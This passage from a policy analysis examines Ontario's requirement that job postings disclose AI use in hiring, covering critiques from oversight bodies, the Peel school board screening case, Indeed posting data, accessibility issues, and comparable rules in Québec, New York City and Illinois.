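The Ontario Human Rights Commission also found the duty to disclose AI use vague. It wanted employers to disclose in postings the stages at which they use AI, their purpose in using it, and how the tools may use data on applicants' personal characteristics. It also wanted the duty to cover all of recruitment, including the software that determines who sees a job advertisement. In 2019, the commission and its federal counterpart had urged Facebook to prevent advertisers from using characteristics such as age or gender to exclude people from seeing job advertisements.

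Extending the disclosure duty to targeted advertising would have done little for the people whom the targeting excludes, because they never see the posting and so can't read a statement in it. To protect them, somebody has to check who is being shown the posting.

The legislature adopted none of the commission's other proposals, which went beyond disclosure. They would have required employers to test their tools for compliance with human rights and privacy law before using them, publish the methods and results, test again as the models changed, and suspend any tool that broke those laws. They would also have let applicants ask how a tool had used their information.

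In *Schedule 2 of Bill 149, the Working for Workers Four Act, 2023* (2024), Ontario's Information and Privacy Commissioner, Patricia Kosseim, objected that the bill required disclosure but gave people no way to challenge an unfair decision that AI had helped to make. It also offered them no protection once they were hired, although employers can use AI to infer an employee's productivity, stress or attention and use the results in decisions about pay, promotion and dismissal. Kosseim wanted employers to explain what their tools produced, and workers to have "meaningful recourse".

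Kosseim traced the problem to a larger gap in Ontario law. About 7.5 million provincially regulated workers had no statutory privacy protection, whereas Québec, British Columbia and Alberta had passed privacy laws covering such workers long ago. A stricter job-posting rule would not have closed that gap, and she argued for a general privacy law instead of "periodic tweaks" to the ESA.

The minister's account of the problem supports the critics' case. At the first hearing, Piccini told the committee that AI systems could determine an applicant's age, sex, race, religion and political affiliation, and could screen someone out within seconds (Legislative Assembly of Ontario, 2024). He called much of this "deeply concerning". Yet an employer that discloses such a system may keep using it unless another law forbids it.

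Ontario's Human Rights Code prohibits discrimination in employment on grounds such as race, sex, age and disability, whether or not an employer uses AI or discloses that use. Applicants therefore don't have to rely on section 8.4 alone for protection. Both public bodies also supported what section 8.4 does require. The commission called it "a positive first step" and Kosseim called it "laudable".

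A rejected applicant has to suspect discrimination before bringing a claim, and then needs evidence of it. The commission argued that opaque tools make discrimination harder to recognize and explain. A disclosure statement may help applicants suspect the software, but it gives them almost no help in finding evidence, and the ESA does not require employers to keep the software's scores.

Lawyers in private practice were also doubtful. Joshua Mandryk, a Toronto labour lawyer, told Law Times that the law should provide "substantive protections", while Marc Kitay thought it was hard to say whether a rule that "just requires disclosure" would change how businesses operate. The lawyers in Lexpert noted that applicants had no right to opt out of AI screening. They also recalled three commitments the province had made about its own use of AI: no secret use, rules based on risk, and uses that reflect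 and protect Ontario's diverse communities. In their view, Bill 149 addressed only the first.

### The Peel school board example

The commission's submission describes an Ontario case that tests the rule well. A review of the Peel District School Board found that the board had vetted prospective teachers with an algorithm that wrongly screened out qualified racialized candidates. The algorithm was designed to match candidates to the board's previous successful hires, so it reproduced the preferences behind those hires. The Government of Ontario's *Reports from the review of the Peel District School Board* dates the review to 28 February 2020, nearly six years before section 8.4 took effect.

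If today's rule had applied to those jobs, the board would probably have had to tell teachers in the postings that it used AI to screen, assess or select applicants.

The teacher would have learned that software might play a part in rejecting the application, but not that it favoured people who resembled earlier hires or that it was turning away qualified racialized candidates. The sentence also would not have offered another way to apply. A teacher who distrusted the software could have chosen not to apply, but the result would have been the same as a rejection.

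The sentence might have been slightly more useful after a rejection. It could have led the teacher to ask how the tool worked, although section 8.4 would not have required the board to answer. A union or a reporter might have asked too, and such public pressure is probably the best chance a disclosure rule has of working. But each teacher would have known about only one rejection, and someone would have to compare many candidates to see the pattern.

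The commission's fuller disclosure might not have exposed the problem either. The board could have truthfully written that it used AI at the first stage to identify promising candidates. Testing would have been much more likely to expose the problem, because a tester could have compared how often the software passed racialized candidates and other candidates with similar qualifications.

The commission also cites a case in which the US government accused an employer of using software that automatically rejected women aged 55 or older and men aged 60 or older. The same applications reached the interview stage when they were resubmitted with different birth dates. Such comparisons can reveal discrimination even when nobody outside the company understands how the software works.

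The American case also shows a gap in Ontario's rule. A fixed age cut-off is probably not AI under the Regulation, so an employer could use one without disclosing it, although using it would still break the Human Rights Code.

### What changed in job postings

The best evidence on how employers responded comes from a July 2026 study by Aubrey Woessner and Brendon Bernard, economists at Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed. Their tracker flags a posting if its title or description contains a term such as "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" or "data science". They then average the daily share of flagged postings over the month.

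From October 2025 to May 2026, the share rose from 9% to 28% in Ontario and from 4% to 12% in the rest of Canada. It averaged 7% in May across nine other advanced economies (the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and six European Union countries). Mentions rose in all 48 occupations that the lab tracks in Ontario, by a median of 18 percentage points.

The rule almost certainly caused most of Ontario's increase in job postings that mention AI. Pharmacy and retail had some of the largest jumps, and it is unlikely that large stores suddenly began seeking AI skills in jobs such as cashier. Beauty salons, dental offices and veterinary clinics changed little, which fits the rule's exemption for small employers.

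Mentions rose by 19 points in Ontario after October, but by no more than four points in any country in the study other than Canada. If Ontario's rise would also have been no more than four points without the rule, then as a rough estimate the rule accounts for at least 15 of the 19 points. Comparing Ontario with the rest of Canada gives only 11 points, but that figure is probably too low because the rule also affected other provinces, where large retailers included AI disclosures in their postings too.

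The spillover also bears on Scassa's warning. Ontario's rule doesn't require a store in Halifax to disclose AI use, so a retailer that does so there is probably using a company-wide template. The disclosure may well be true if the retailer screens applicants everywhere with the same software. But its appearance in Halifax postings suggests that at least some large employers treat the statement as standard text rather than writing it for each job.

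The 28% figure doesn't measure compliance. It includes postings that ask for AI skills, which presumably made up most flagged postings before the rule. It would also include a posting that promised *not* to use AI, if it spelled out "artificial intelligence". The remaining 72% includes postings from exempt employers, employers that don't use AI on applicants, and employers breaking the law, and the tracker can't separate these groups.

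Woessner and Bernard think the 28% figure probably understates how common AI is in hiring, because some employers are exempt and others have not complied. That is plausible, but blanket statements can inflate the figure, since they can appear in postings for jobs where the employer uses no AI. Lawson Lundell's *Do You Need to Tell Job Candidates if You Are Using AI* cites a survey in which over 25% of Canadian hiring managers had used AI in recruitment in 2025. The similarity to 28% means little, because the survey counted managers rather than postings, and "recruitment" includes uses of AI that don't trigger the Ontario rule.

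To measure compliance, someone would have to find out which employers use AI on applicants and then check whether their postings disclose it. The ministry could do that through inspections, but no one could do it with Indeed's data.

The study's only finding about applicants' behaviour is that, outside the tech sector, postings that mentioned AI drew about as many applications per day in 2026 as those that did not. Woessner and Bernard suggest that job seekers either weren't especially put off or hadn't noticed. Applicants may also dislike AI screening but apply because they need the job. Postings that mention AI probably come more often from large employers, which may attract more applications anyway, so the comparison could hide some deterrent effect. Woessner and Bernard did not ask applicants whether they had read or understood the statements.

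The result is mildly reassuring for employers. Canadian HR Reporter's *AI in hiring* had warned that a more detailed statement could deter candidates who disagreed with a company's use of AI. The study found no sign that mentioning AI deters applicants, but it did not compare detailed statements with minimal ones.

Many of the postings went beyond the legal minimum by adding that people make the final hiring decisions. Scassa had expected employers to disclose less, but this statement doesn't mean that anyone reads the applications the software ranks low.

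### Accessibility and a chance to respond

By autumn 2026, commentators considered disclosure settled and were asking what should come next. Matthew McCarthy, a Vancouver employment lawyer quoted in Canadian HR Reporter's *Ontario*, said the rule answered applicants' main complaint, not knowing that an employer used AI. He added that "a pile of other potential liability issues" remained.

Writing for Canadian HR Reporter in 2026, Lorin MacDonald argued in *Does your hiring AI comply with accessibility law, not just privacy law?* that an employer can disclose its AI and still exclude qualified people with disabilities. An online test may not work with a screen reader, or a video interview may lack accurate captions. Software that analyses speech may mistake a stutter for uncertainty, so an applicant can complete every step and still receive an unfair score.

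Ontario's accessibility rules already require employers to tell applicants that accommodation is available during recruitment, and to consult those selected for an assessment who ask for accommodation. The Human Rights Code requires employers to accommodate applicants up to the point of undue hardship, even when the employer bought the software from a vendor.

Applicants can use these rights much more effectively if they know what they will face. A person with a stutter cannot learn from the required statement that they should expect a scored video interview. The commission's proposal that employers disclose the stage and purpose of AI use would have made a practical difference to that person.

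*Should rejected job candidates be given a chance to respond?* (Wilson, 2026) describes a proposal by Gleb Tsipursky, a behavioural scientist who runs a consultancy. The AI tool would explain why an applicant seems a poor fit and let them respond before the decision is final. The applicant could then correct a misread employment date or show that they gained the right experience under unfamiliar job titles.

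The proposal would create work for employers. An employer that rejects 580 of 600 applicants might receive hundreds of responses, which would achieve little if it fed them back into the same software. The government side, which had opposed the consent motion on grounds of cost, could object to this proposal for the same reason. Still, a chance to respond directly addresses Kosseim's complaint about recourse, which no rewording of the disclosure statement could do.

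### Stronger duties elsewhere

Québec and New York City both require more than Ontario. Section 12.1 of the Québec Official Publisher's *Protection of Personal Information in the Private Sector* (1993) requires a business that makes a decision about someone exclusively by automated processing to tell that person by the time it communicates the decision. On request, the business must give the main reasons and the personal information it used. It must also give the person a chance to put their case to an employee who can review the decision. This is close to what Tsipursky proposed, but the word "exclusively" may exclude cases where a recruiter takes part, which Ontario's rule covers. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144* (2021) bars employers from screening with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year and the employer has published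 a summary of the results. Employers must also give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice, including the qualifications and characteristics that the tool will assess.

A New York-style audit might have caught the Peel problem, because it compares selection or scoring rates by race and sex. But according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any specific action in response to a bad result, although anti-discrimination laws still apply. The law also allows a general notice on an employer's website, which is open to much the same criticism as Ontario's blanket statements. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the state comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective",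 partly because it handled complaints poorly.

Québec's law also undercuts the ministry's claim that Ontario's rule was the first of its kind in Canada. In 2021, Québec's legislature added section 12.1, whose wording covers employers that reject applicants using software alone. Another section from the same year requires advance notice of technology that profiles people, for example by analysing their work performance. Neither section mentions AI, so Lawson Lundell's narrower claim that Ontario is the only province with an "AI-specific law" is easier to defend.

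Illinois has a disclosure duty similar to Ontario's, and both began on 1 January 2026, although Indeed Hiring Lab called Ontario "unique" in requiring employers to disclose AI use in recruiting or screening. The Illinois duty covers job applicants as well as employees, according to Bloomberg Government's *Illinois Proposes Notice Rules for AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). The law also prohibits employers from using AI in hiring in ways that have a discriminatory effect, as Crowell & Moring's *Artificial Intelligence in Employment Update* (2024) explains. Illinois withdrew its draft rules on the content of the notice in June 2026, but Seyfarth's *Illinois Department of Human Rights Temporarily Withdraws Proposed Rules* (2026) notes that the duty remained in force. According to JD Supra, a law Illinois passed in 2019 requires employers to explain how the AI works and get the applicant's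 consent before using it to analyze video interviews. Ontario differs from Québec and New York City in requiring the disclosure in the public job posting, where people can read it before they decide to apply.
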